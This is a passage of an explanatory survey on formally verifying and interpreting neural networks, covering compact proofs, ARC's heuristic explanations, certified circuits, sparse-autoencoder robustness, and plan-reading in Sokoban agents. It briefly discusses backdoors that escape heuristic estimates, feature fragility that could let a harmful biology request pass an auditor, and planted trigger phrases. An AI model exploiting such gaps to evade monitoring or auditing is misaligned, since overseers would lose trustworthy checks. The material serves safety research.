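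Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless noise, because they have no known pattern that would show how they combine. Suppose the correct answer scores 5 points higher than the next-best answer, and 100 small errors each move that margin up or down by 0.1. In the worst case, they all reduce the margin, by a total of 10, and the network gets the answer wrong. If the directions are random and independent, the total is typically about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$, and the chance that the errors erase the whole margin is less than one in a million. With 10,000 such errors, the worst case is 1,000 and the typical total is 10. The gap between a worst-case proof and the network's normal behavior therefore grows with the size of the network.

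Better interpretability might not solve this. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation a person could understand for why small errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, an account of everything meaningful in a network could still not be enough for a proof.

### Arithmetic, groups and a small language model

The first models had no MLPs, which do much of the computation in ordinary transformers. The obvious next task was modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Researchers had studied such networks closely, but according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), one well-known explanation treated the MLP as a black box and another relied on running it on every input. The paper instead explains the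 MLP as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of many narrow slices.

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements, such as two rotations of a square, into a third. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks trained on group operations represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that this explanation and a later one missed much of the networks' internal structure. It offered a fuller explanation and tested it with compact proofs, which succeeded for a large fraction of the models. Many of the models for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation.

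A failed proof was therefore useful evidence that the researchers had misunderstood that model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, whichever method produced it. The explanation goes into a program that computes a worst-case bound, and a good explanation should give a tight bound with little computation. This is a stricter test than asking whether a feature's label sounds right. Grading explanations is probably the most practical use of compact proofs so far, since nobody needs a guarantee about networks this small.

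Each of these proofs also required researchers to write a new argument by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate that step with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and limits how far the real activations can be from the crosscoder's description:

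$$\varepsilon_l \le c_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible gap at layer $l$, $c_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply an existing gap, and $e_l$ is the new error the layer adds. Suppose the gap starts at zero, and each layer can double it and adds 0.1. After ten layers the bound is $0.1 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 102.3$, although the new errors add up to only 1.

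The researchers tried to prove a bound on the performance of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. It is the largest model for which these studies attempt such a proof. The bound was vacuous for the whole model but not within a single MLP layer.

Part of the error arises because the proof assumes that one feature determines each neuron's input. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only 30 per cent of that input on average. When the researchers trained the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features' contributions, the share rose to 80 per cent, while the reconstruction error grew by only 20 per cent. So researchers can train a replacement network to be easier to reason about, but in this line of work the useful guarantees for whole networks still cover only tiny ones trained on mathematical tasks.

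### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' study, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the standard of proof is too strict. A proof has to allow for every way that parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Dismissing the irrelevant interactions would require a proof that they have no structure, and such proofs are notoriously hard to find. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nearly everyone expects it.

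ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead, which give a best estimate by treating parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the 100 small errors, the estimated total would be about 0, give or take 1. If someone later noticed that all the errors reduce the lead, the estimate would change to a loss of 10. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the models that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are.

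A heuristic explanation, however, is only as good as the search for structure behind it. The search could miss a backdoor that an attacker has hidden well, and the method would then give high confidence to a wrong estimate. A valid proof cannot fail in this way. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search will make the estimates reliable, but it does not yet have a general method for such a search.

ARC also needed a way to tell good heuristic explanations from bad ones, since it could no longer ask whether they were valid proofs. It measures them by surprise accounting:

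$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

The unit is the bit, the surprise of one fair coin flip. The first term counts the arbitrary facts the explanation uses, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation. In ARC's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are $2^8$ = 256 possible inputs, so without any explanation the constant output is as surprising as 256 coin flips all coming up heads.

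| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so each TRUE carries only $\log_2(4/3)$ = 0.415 bits of surprise, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR and not an AND takes one more bit. The pattern of NOT gates explains little by itself, but together with the pairing of AND and OR gates, it shows that the two halves always give opposite answers. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

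This measure penalises both vague explanations and needlessly detailed ones. A list of all 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained but would itself take 256 bits. In this example, the best explanation is also a proof. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

### Competing with random sampling

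In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more easily tested goal of estimating a network's average behaviour at least as well as random sampling does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that for any network, there is a short explanation that would let a "mechanistic" method match sampling's accuracy with the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the method must reason from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

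ARC expects such methods to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a disastrous output requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of disaster is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas estimating the probability of disaster by random testing would take about $10^{18}$.

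People would not need to understand these explanations. ARC says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm would process it. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Under that definition, an explanation might help verify a network without giving an engineer any idea how to debug it.

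*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's clearest success so far, a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through the network. For example, suppose two units each receive an input from the standard normal distribution. After a ReLU, each has an average of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40. If the output is three times the first unit minus the second, its average is $3 \times 0.40 - 0.40 = 0.80$.

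In a deeper network, the averages alone are not enough to calculate what the next ReLU does, so the method also tracks how much each unit varies and how pairs of units vary together. More detailed versions also track relationships among three or four units. The method passes these statistics from layer to layer to the output.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, the best version of the method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error, and that the saving factor grows in proportion to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLUs. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

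The results for rare events matter more for safety. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 random tests. That many random tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of producing such an event, so a tester would nearly always conclude that it never happens.

However, networks with random weights haven't learned anything. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the method's guarantees may fail once training starts changing the weights. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained, but it had not solved the problem. ARC has since launched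 a public contest to improve its algorithms, again for MLPs with random weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme in 2026, describes how ARC hopes to handle trained networks by recording structure as it forms during training and giving that record to the estimator. Developers would then train the model until its estimated probability of catastrophe was acceptably low. Watching training matters because most cryptographers believe that an algorithm can be disguised so thoroughly that no practical analysis of the finished code reveals how it works. Studying a network's weights after training would be hopeless if someone had disguised them this way.

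The plan also needs a mathematical definition of a catastrophe and a way to handle real users' inputs, which follow no known formula. The researcher acknowledges that the step from structure to better estimates is still mostly a collection of half-formed ideas. ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and he writes that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag."

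## Certifying circuits and replacement networks

Gross and colleagues used an explanation to prove a bound on a network's accuracy. Formal verification can also check the explanation itself, by proving that a circuit or a replacement network stays close to the original model on every input in a stated region. Faithfulness tests usually compare the two on a sample of inputs, so they can miss a disagreement on an input only slightly different from those tested.

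### How a verifier bounds outputs

The standard tool for such proofs is a program called a neural network verifier. It takes a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $U$ of unsafe outputs, and tries to prove that

$$f(x) \notin U \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For a traffic-sign classifier, $X$ might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 0.001 in each pixel. $U$ would contain every output that gives some other sign the highest score. $X$ contains too many images to test one at a time, so the verifier calculates bounds on each layer's outputs from the bounds on its inputs, and checks whether the final bounds overlap $U$.

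These bounds are often wider than the true range. Suppose a network passes an input between −1 and 1 through two identical ReLU units and subtracts one result from the other. The output is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each number computes a range of 0 to 1 for each unit, and therefore a range of −1 to 1 for the difference.

A better method records how each number depends on the input. Over this range, a ReLU's output is always within 0.25 of the line $0.5x + 0.25$. The two lines cancel in the subtraction and leave only the errors, so the bound narrows to between −0.5 and 0.5. Splitting the range at zero gives the exact answer, because both units output 0 when $x$ is negative and $x$ when it is positive.

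Verifying a large network may take exponentially many splits. The exact problem is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case quickly. In practice, a verifier returns a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. If its bounds are loose, it may fail to prove a true statement, but any proof it returns is still valid.

### Circuits that match a model over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits in image models. They call a circuit $C$ input-robust if

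$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Here $f_G$ is the full model, and $f_C$ is the same model with everything outside the circuit ($\overline{C}$) held at constant values $\alpha$, which were zero in these experiments. The region $Z$ consists of small neighbourhoods around a few chosen images, and $\delta$ is the largest difference the researchers allow. For classifiers, they compared only the scores for the correct class.

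Standard verifiers accept one network at a time, but this definition involves two, so the researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full model. Both receive the same input, and the combined network outputs both sets of scores. An output is unsafe if the two sets of scores differ by more than $\delta$.

The search for a circuit is greedy. It starts with the whole model and considers each component in turn, from the last layer back to the first. If the verifier can prove that the circuit still matches the model without that component, the search removes it permanently. The sampling-based method used for comparison works the same way but checks only the chosen images, not their neighbourhoods.

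| Model's task | Components in the model | Average circuit size, sampling | Average circuit size, certified | Sampling-based circuits that were robust (%) | Time per certified circuit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 10 |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5 | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 17 |
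| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 3 |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction, but most sampling-based circuits stopped matching the model on some input very close to the images used to find them. Certification took thousands of times longer than sampling, which needed less than half a second per circuit, even though the models are tiny by current standards (the digit model has about 10,500 weights).

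The failure rate of the sampling-based circuits depends on what counts as a match. In the table, a digit circuit fails if its score for the correct digit is off by more than 2, even if that digit still scores highest. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct digit keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the sampling-based circuits passed.

Each certificate also covers only three images of one class and, for digits, changes of at most 0.01 in each pixel. Allowing changes of 0.05 raised the average certified circuit to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, and a circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains almost nothing. The taxiing circuits already included most of the filters, with 6.8 of 8 on average.

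A certificate shows that the circuit matches the model, but the model may still be wrong. To check the model's behavior, an engineer could also prove a property of the circuit. For example, if the circuit's score for "stop" is always at least 5 and $\delta$ is 2, the model's score is always at least 3. However, the verifier had to process the full model to certify the circuit, so it could probably have proved the same property of the model directly with less computation.

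Certified circuits may be more useful for debugging than sampling-based ones, because they include components that matter only when the input changes slightly. For one picture of a bird, the certified circuit contained a first-layer filter that the sampling-based circuit lacked. Of the certified circuit's first-layer filters, only this one responded positively in the area where an adversarial change was concentrated. The researchers offer this example only as an illustration.

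### Circuits that look minimal

People usually want the smallest circuit that works, because an extra component suggests a mechanism that isn't necessary. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show that "smallest" has several meanings. The network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and combines six components with XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two values is 1.

| Component | Value |
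|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | 0 |

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so the duplicates cancel and the network outputs $x_2$. The circuit made of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ also outputs $x_2$. Removing $v_1$ leaves 0, and removing either of the others leaves $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. Removing any one component therefore breaks the circuit, which makes it "locally minimal". But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which gives the right output alone. The circuit is therefore not "subset-minimal", a stronger property that requires that no combination of components be removable. An engineer who relied on the weaker test would wrongly conclude that the network needs $x_1$ to compute its answer.

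Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. The pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ is subset-minimal because together they give $x_1$ XOR ($x_1$ XOR $x_2$), which is $x_2$, and neither gives $x_2$ alone. But $v_1$ gives $x_2$ by itself.

The greedy search is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit only if adding components to a working circuit never stops it from working. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because $v_1$ works alone but not with $v_2$. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds under a stricter test, in which the circuit must match the model for all values that the components outside it could take on inputs from a region at least as large as $Z$. The proof also assumes that values from different inputs can occur together.

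This stricter treatment of the removed components addresses an old complaint about ablation, that setting them to zero or to their average is arbitrary. When the removed components could vary over a region, only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or average values still matched the model. The certified circuits were about the same size, but finding each one for the object classifier took about 90 minutes.

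### Circuits that depend on the examples

A circuit can also change because the researcher picked different examples of the same thing. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this that works with any method of finding circuits. They delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p_{del}$, run the method on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component enters the final circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and stays out if it is absent from more than that share. For anything in between, the procedure makes no decision. The decisions it does make would stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

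$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{del} = 0.9$, the fraction is 5.67, so the guarantee covers five changes. With $p_{del} = 0.5$, it covers none, so a useful guarantee requires circuits that survive the loss of most of the data. The researchers estimate the shares from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

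This method needs no neural network verifier, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to standard image models and to GPT-2 small. In one case, the method dropped a neuron for birds from the circuit for "African crocodile" and kept one for teeth. In the best cases, the certified circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones or had up to 80 per cent fewer components. However, the guarantee covers only stability, so a method that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would also pass.

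### Features that change with the wording

In language models, circuits often consist of features from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, so an error in the replacement network carries over to the circuit. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in September, asked whether a sentence keeps its features when someone rewords it. They measured the overlap between two lists of active features, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard index:

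$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. If two lists of 20 features share 10, they contain 30 different features between them and score 10/30, or 0.33.

The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and from each one chose a word with several meanings. They changed the words before it and compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word. They did this for nine sets of replacement networks across five models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. The table gives the overlap at each set's worst layer.

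| Change to the sentence | GPT-2 sparse autoencoders | The other eight sets |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced with a synonym | 0.27 | 0.37 to 0.70 |
| All earlier content words replaced with synonyms | 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Sentence rewritten by a language model | 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.38 |

The paper's headline figures, falls of 73 and 95 per cent, come from the GPT-2 autoencoders, which did worst at every level. GPT-2's transcoders had the highest overlap after one synonym substitution, at 0.70, or about 16 of the 20 features.

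Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the rewordings, drew the smallest box that contained them, and searched the box for the point where the features changed most. These scores come from that search, not from actual reworded sentences, and the box includes many points that no rewording produces. If two rewordings gave the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (1, 0) and (0, 1). GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 numbers instead of two, so a box around them can have many more such corners.

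The same caution applies to the paper's most alarming example, a request about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. The permitted change was as small as replacing "someone" with "somebody". The search found a point in the box where all four biology features dropped out of the top eight, so an auditor who relied on them might approve the request. This shows that the autoencoder is fragile near the sentence, but not that typing "somebody" would mislead an auditor.

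### Certifying a replacement network

Stable features are worth little if the replacement network is unfaithful. One that showed the same harmless features for every input would have a perfect Jaccard index. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the error. They call a sparse autoencoder $\delta$-equivalent to the model over a region $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

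The left side is the largest error in any single number of the activation vector. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and the MLP's. As Hadad and colleagues did with circuits, the researchers feed both networks the same input and use a verifier to compute an upper bound on the worst error. A search for points where the error is large gives a lower bound. Testing one sentence at one layer typically took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

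For GPT-2's autoencoders, the certified error was below 1 at layer 1 but grew in later layers. The lower bound also grew, so the increase reflects real errors and not only loose bounds.

The researchers then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of errors possible over a region. This made the certified bound about 90 per cent tighter and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but the autoencoder reconstructed unchanged sentences slightly less accurately. The benefit also depends on the size of the region. In a separate test with regions extending only 0.01 either way, retraining loosened the bound from 11 to 30.

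The error was still large after a 90 per cent improvement. The retrained autoencoder's median bound was about 50, although the regions typically extended less than 1 in either direction. The bound was above 870 for a quarter of the sentences.

Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. A feature counts as certain if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value.

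The autoencoder may not be to blame for this, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21 per cent of the one-synonym rewordings. If the model processes a sentence and its rewording differently, a faithful autoencoder should show different features. But most of the rewordings left the prediction unchanged, and a changed prediction may be as minor as "a" in place of "the". The 21 per cent also comes from real sentences, whereas the feature results come from worst points in a box, so the two are hard to compare. A fairer test would run the model onward from those same worst points. If its output stayed the same while the features changed, the autoencoder would more clearly be at fault.

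All of these certificates cover one layer at a time, and nobody has yet verified the whole model. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying it in stages, by proving that every possible output of one block falls inside the region certified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified region is about five times too small for that. They also point out that a faithful replacement network can still lack a feature for some dangerous idea, in which case an auditor who reads its features will never find that idea.

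### Checking the steps of an explanation

A circuit can match a model's output perfectly even when researchers' explanation of its intermediate steps is wrong. Causal abstraction, a framework from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tests the explanation by treating it as a small causal model and linking each of its variables to part of the network. If the explanation is correct, changing one of its variables should have the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

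Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that it starts by adding the first two. A researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the activations thought to hold the sum of the first two numbers from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The procedure is ordinary patching, except that the researcher uses the explanation to predict the exact output. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

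Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this score depends only on the final output and doesn't directly measure what the activations represent. They borrow an idea from program analysis and require two translations for every step, one from activations to the explanation's symbols and one back. An explanation then has to satisfy four axioms.

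| | One step at a time | All steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the intermediate results | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Put the explanation's result into the network and compare the output | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Let $a_i(x)$ be the network's activations after step $i$, $R_i$ the translation into symbols, and $h_i$ the explanation's version of that step. Component equivalence requires

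$$\Pr_x\left[R_i(a_i(x)) = h_i\big(R_{i-1}(a_{i-1}(x))\big)\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

In the addition example, if the input is 1, 2, 3, the symbols read from the network after the first step should be 3 (the sum 1 + 2) and 3 (the number still to add).

Sequences of steps need to be checked as well as single steps, because small errors compound from one step to the next, as they do along a path in an attribution graph. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a well-known explanation of how a network does modular addition came with evidence for single steps but not for whole sequences.

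They applied the axioms to that network and to a new one, a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five true-or-false variables can be true. They concluded that the transformer first reads the formula's clauses and then tries the $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations of values. They report that both explanations satisfy the axioms. However, they checked the axioms on random test inputs and calculated a confidence interval for $\varepsilon$, so the tests can miss failures on rare inputs. Causal abstraction, as researchers normally use it, has the same limit.

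### Exact claims about a limited set of inputs

Supporters of formal methods argue that researchers should stop aiming for global guarantees and instead prove exact statements about limited sets of inputs. Nobody can prove that a chat model will never produce harmful text, since the range of possible prompts is too large and "harmful" has no formal definition. Software engineers similarly can't prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that one of its routines never reads memory it shouldn't.

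For a network, the equivalent might be a proof that a circuit never activates a forbidden feature on a given set of inputs. Such proofs could also help with debugging. An engineer who thinks a circuit causes a fault could have a verifier search for any input in the set that triggers the fault while the circuit is inactive. If one exists, the diagnosis is incomplete. After a repair, the engineer could try to prove that the fault is gone and that no other output has changed for inputs in the set, which would be a much stronger guarantee than passing a regression test.

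The dangerous inputs may lie outside the set that the proof covers. Someone who wants a bank's chatbot to disclose an account number will look for prompts that its developers never considered. A proof that covers every rewording of ordinary customer questions would miss a planted trigger phrase, as testers would, because the phrase isn't among the inputs they thought to check. Sometimes a developer can enforce the boundary, for example by rejecting forms with unexpected values before they reach the network, but a general chat model has to accept whatever people type.

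Bounds can be proved for a larger set of inputs, but they loosen quickly as the set grows. In Ladner and Althoff's tests on layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the verifier could not determine whether 5,336 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features would be active when one word changed to a synonym. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, that number rose to 131,037, and the median bound on the error grew from 0.2 to 1.9. These were harmless rewordings of Wikipedia sentences, and an attacker's prompt would probably differ much more from the original text.

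## Recurrent networks, diffusion models, game players and robots

Most of the evidence so far comes from transformers that process text. Probes, patching and steering require only that a researcher can read and change a network's activations, so in principle they work on almost any kind of network. The difficulty is choosing which activations to read or change.

### Language models that carry a state

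A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state, a fixed-size list of numbers, from each item to the next. Mamba, a language model of a recurrent kind called a state-space model, does this in every layer. In simplified form, a layer computes

$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. The tables $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current token, and $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives. If it keeps 90 per cent at every token, a contribution of 1 shrinks to $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, ten tokens later.

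Researchers have to intervene in different places in a Mamba model than in a transformer. A transformer's attention heads can fetch information directly from any earlier token, so a researcher can patch the connection between two positions. In a Mamba layer, nearly everything from earlier tokens has to pass through the state, so patching the state replaces the layer's whole memory of the text so far. To replace only one token's contribution, a researcher can patch that token's input instead.

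*Towards Universality* (2024) looks for an induction circuit in Mamba, which would let the model repeat a pair of tokens it has seen. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later says "Harry", the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. The study uses path patching, in which a copied activation can affect the output only along chosen paths. Patching the state just before the second "Harry" had by far the largest effect at layer 17 and almost none at most other layers. Within that layer, the information about the pair seemed to enter the state one token after the first "Potter", later than a researcher used to transformers might expect.

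*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses another standard task from transformer research, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model behaves correctly on both tasks, so these studies show that circuit-finding also works on Mamba but don't test it on faulty behaviour.

### Diffusion models and repeated steps

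A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in many tokens over repeated steps. Each position goes through the network many times, with more of the surrounding text filled in each time. The activations change with the share of tokens that are still masked, so a sparse autoencoder trained at one stage may not work well at another. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trains autoencoders for four such models on activations sampled evenly across masking rates. It also adapts the logit lens to show when and at which layer the model settles on each token, which helps in choosing which layers to train the autoencoders on.

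*DLM-Scope* (2026) instead trains one autoencoder on masked positions, where the model has to predict a missing token, and another on unmasked ones. This lets researchers see how masking affects the features. But the two autoencoders learn separate lists of features, so an engineer tracing a wrong word from first guess to final text would have to match the features up.

Models that generate images by gradually removing noise pose the same problem, and *SharedSAE* (2026) describes how researchers have dealt with it. Early work trained a separate autoencoder for each place in the network. SAeUron then pooled one block's activations from all the denoising steps, and TIDE also gave the autoencoder information about the current step. SharedSAE learns one list of features for several blocks and all the steps. If a feature keeps its meaning throughout, an engineer could see when an unwanted object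 first appears and intervene at that point. Sharing a list doesn't guarantee that a feature's meaning stays the same, so someone would still have to check the labels at different steps.

### Models that use only some of their parts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This should help with debugging, because if the router picks 4 of 32 experts, the other 28 in that layer contribute nothing at that token and the engineer can ignore them.

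Working out what the chosen experts do is harder. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that how often a model uses an expert reveals little about what that expert has learned. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, report that attempts to explain routing have mostly failed when they relied on the common assumption that each expert covers one subject, such as law or chemistry. They propose that each expert handles a set of unrelated, narrow features, which might be legal citations, closing brackets and Spanish verbs. An expert would then resemble a polysemantic neuron on a larger scale.

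The method finds the sparse autoencoder features that best predict which tokens go to an expert, then combines them into one written description. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, these descriptions had about 65 per cent higher detection accuracy than ones based on token statistics. Token statistics are a weak baseline, so this result doesn't by itself show how reliable the descriptions are. For now, routing helps engineers rule out parts of the model more than it helps them explain the rest.

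### Reading a plan in Sokoban

An engineer debugging an agent trained by reward would like to read its plan before it acts. Researchers have studied plan-reading most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent in these studies, known as DRC, is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer has 32 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but it solves more puzzles when it gets extra time before moving, which suggests but does not prove that it plans.

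Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for the agent's plan. They gave every square two labels, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was one of four directions or "never". The labels came from the rest of the game, so a probe could get them right only by predicting the future. Each probe read the 32 numbers for a single square in one layer and had 5 × 32 = 160 weights.

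The probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Letting them also read neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square. Drawn as arrows, the box predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way. A few rounds of computation later, the predictions had changed to a longer route that worked.

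To find out whether the plan controlled the agent's moves, the researchers changed it. If $g_{x,y}$ is the list of activations at one square and $w_k$ is the probe's weights for label $k$, they set

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

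| Layer | Agent's route changed (%) | With random vectors (%) | Box's route changed (%) | With random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Each type of intervention covered 200 levels, but these were 25 designs in eight orientations, and the results for random vectors varied widely. Across snapshots from the first 50 million training steps, the better the probes could read the agent's plans, the more extra puzzles it solved when given time to wait.

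Bush and colleagues also steered the agent towards good moves on levels it could not solve alone. This is further evidence that the agent's plan affects its moves, but steering is of limited use for repairing an agent if the engineer has to know the solution first.

### Testing the plan on harder levels

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports stricter tests of a similar agent on difficult levels from a standard collection. The researchers' box probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan for a single box move had the intended effect 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted any of the three other directions as a success and excluded moves that would obviously trap the box.

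A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted them fairly well, but changing the activations it used altered the agent's next move only 7 per cent of the time. An engineer who trusted the probe's predictions would have tried to control the agent through activations that barely affect it.

The probes also helped explain an apparent bug. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster during the circle than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The circles therefore seem to give the network time to finish its plan, and training it to avoid them might have made it play worse. The waiting test doesn't require access to activations, but it doesn't show what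 the network does with the extra time.

### From channels to a repair

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan could be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that store the future routes of boxes or the agent. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels cut it by 41.3 per cent.

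Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent using the earlier probe. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the probe also giving weight to channels that only happen to correlate with the plan.

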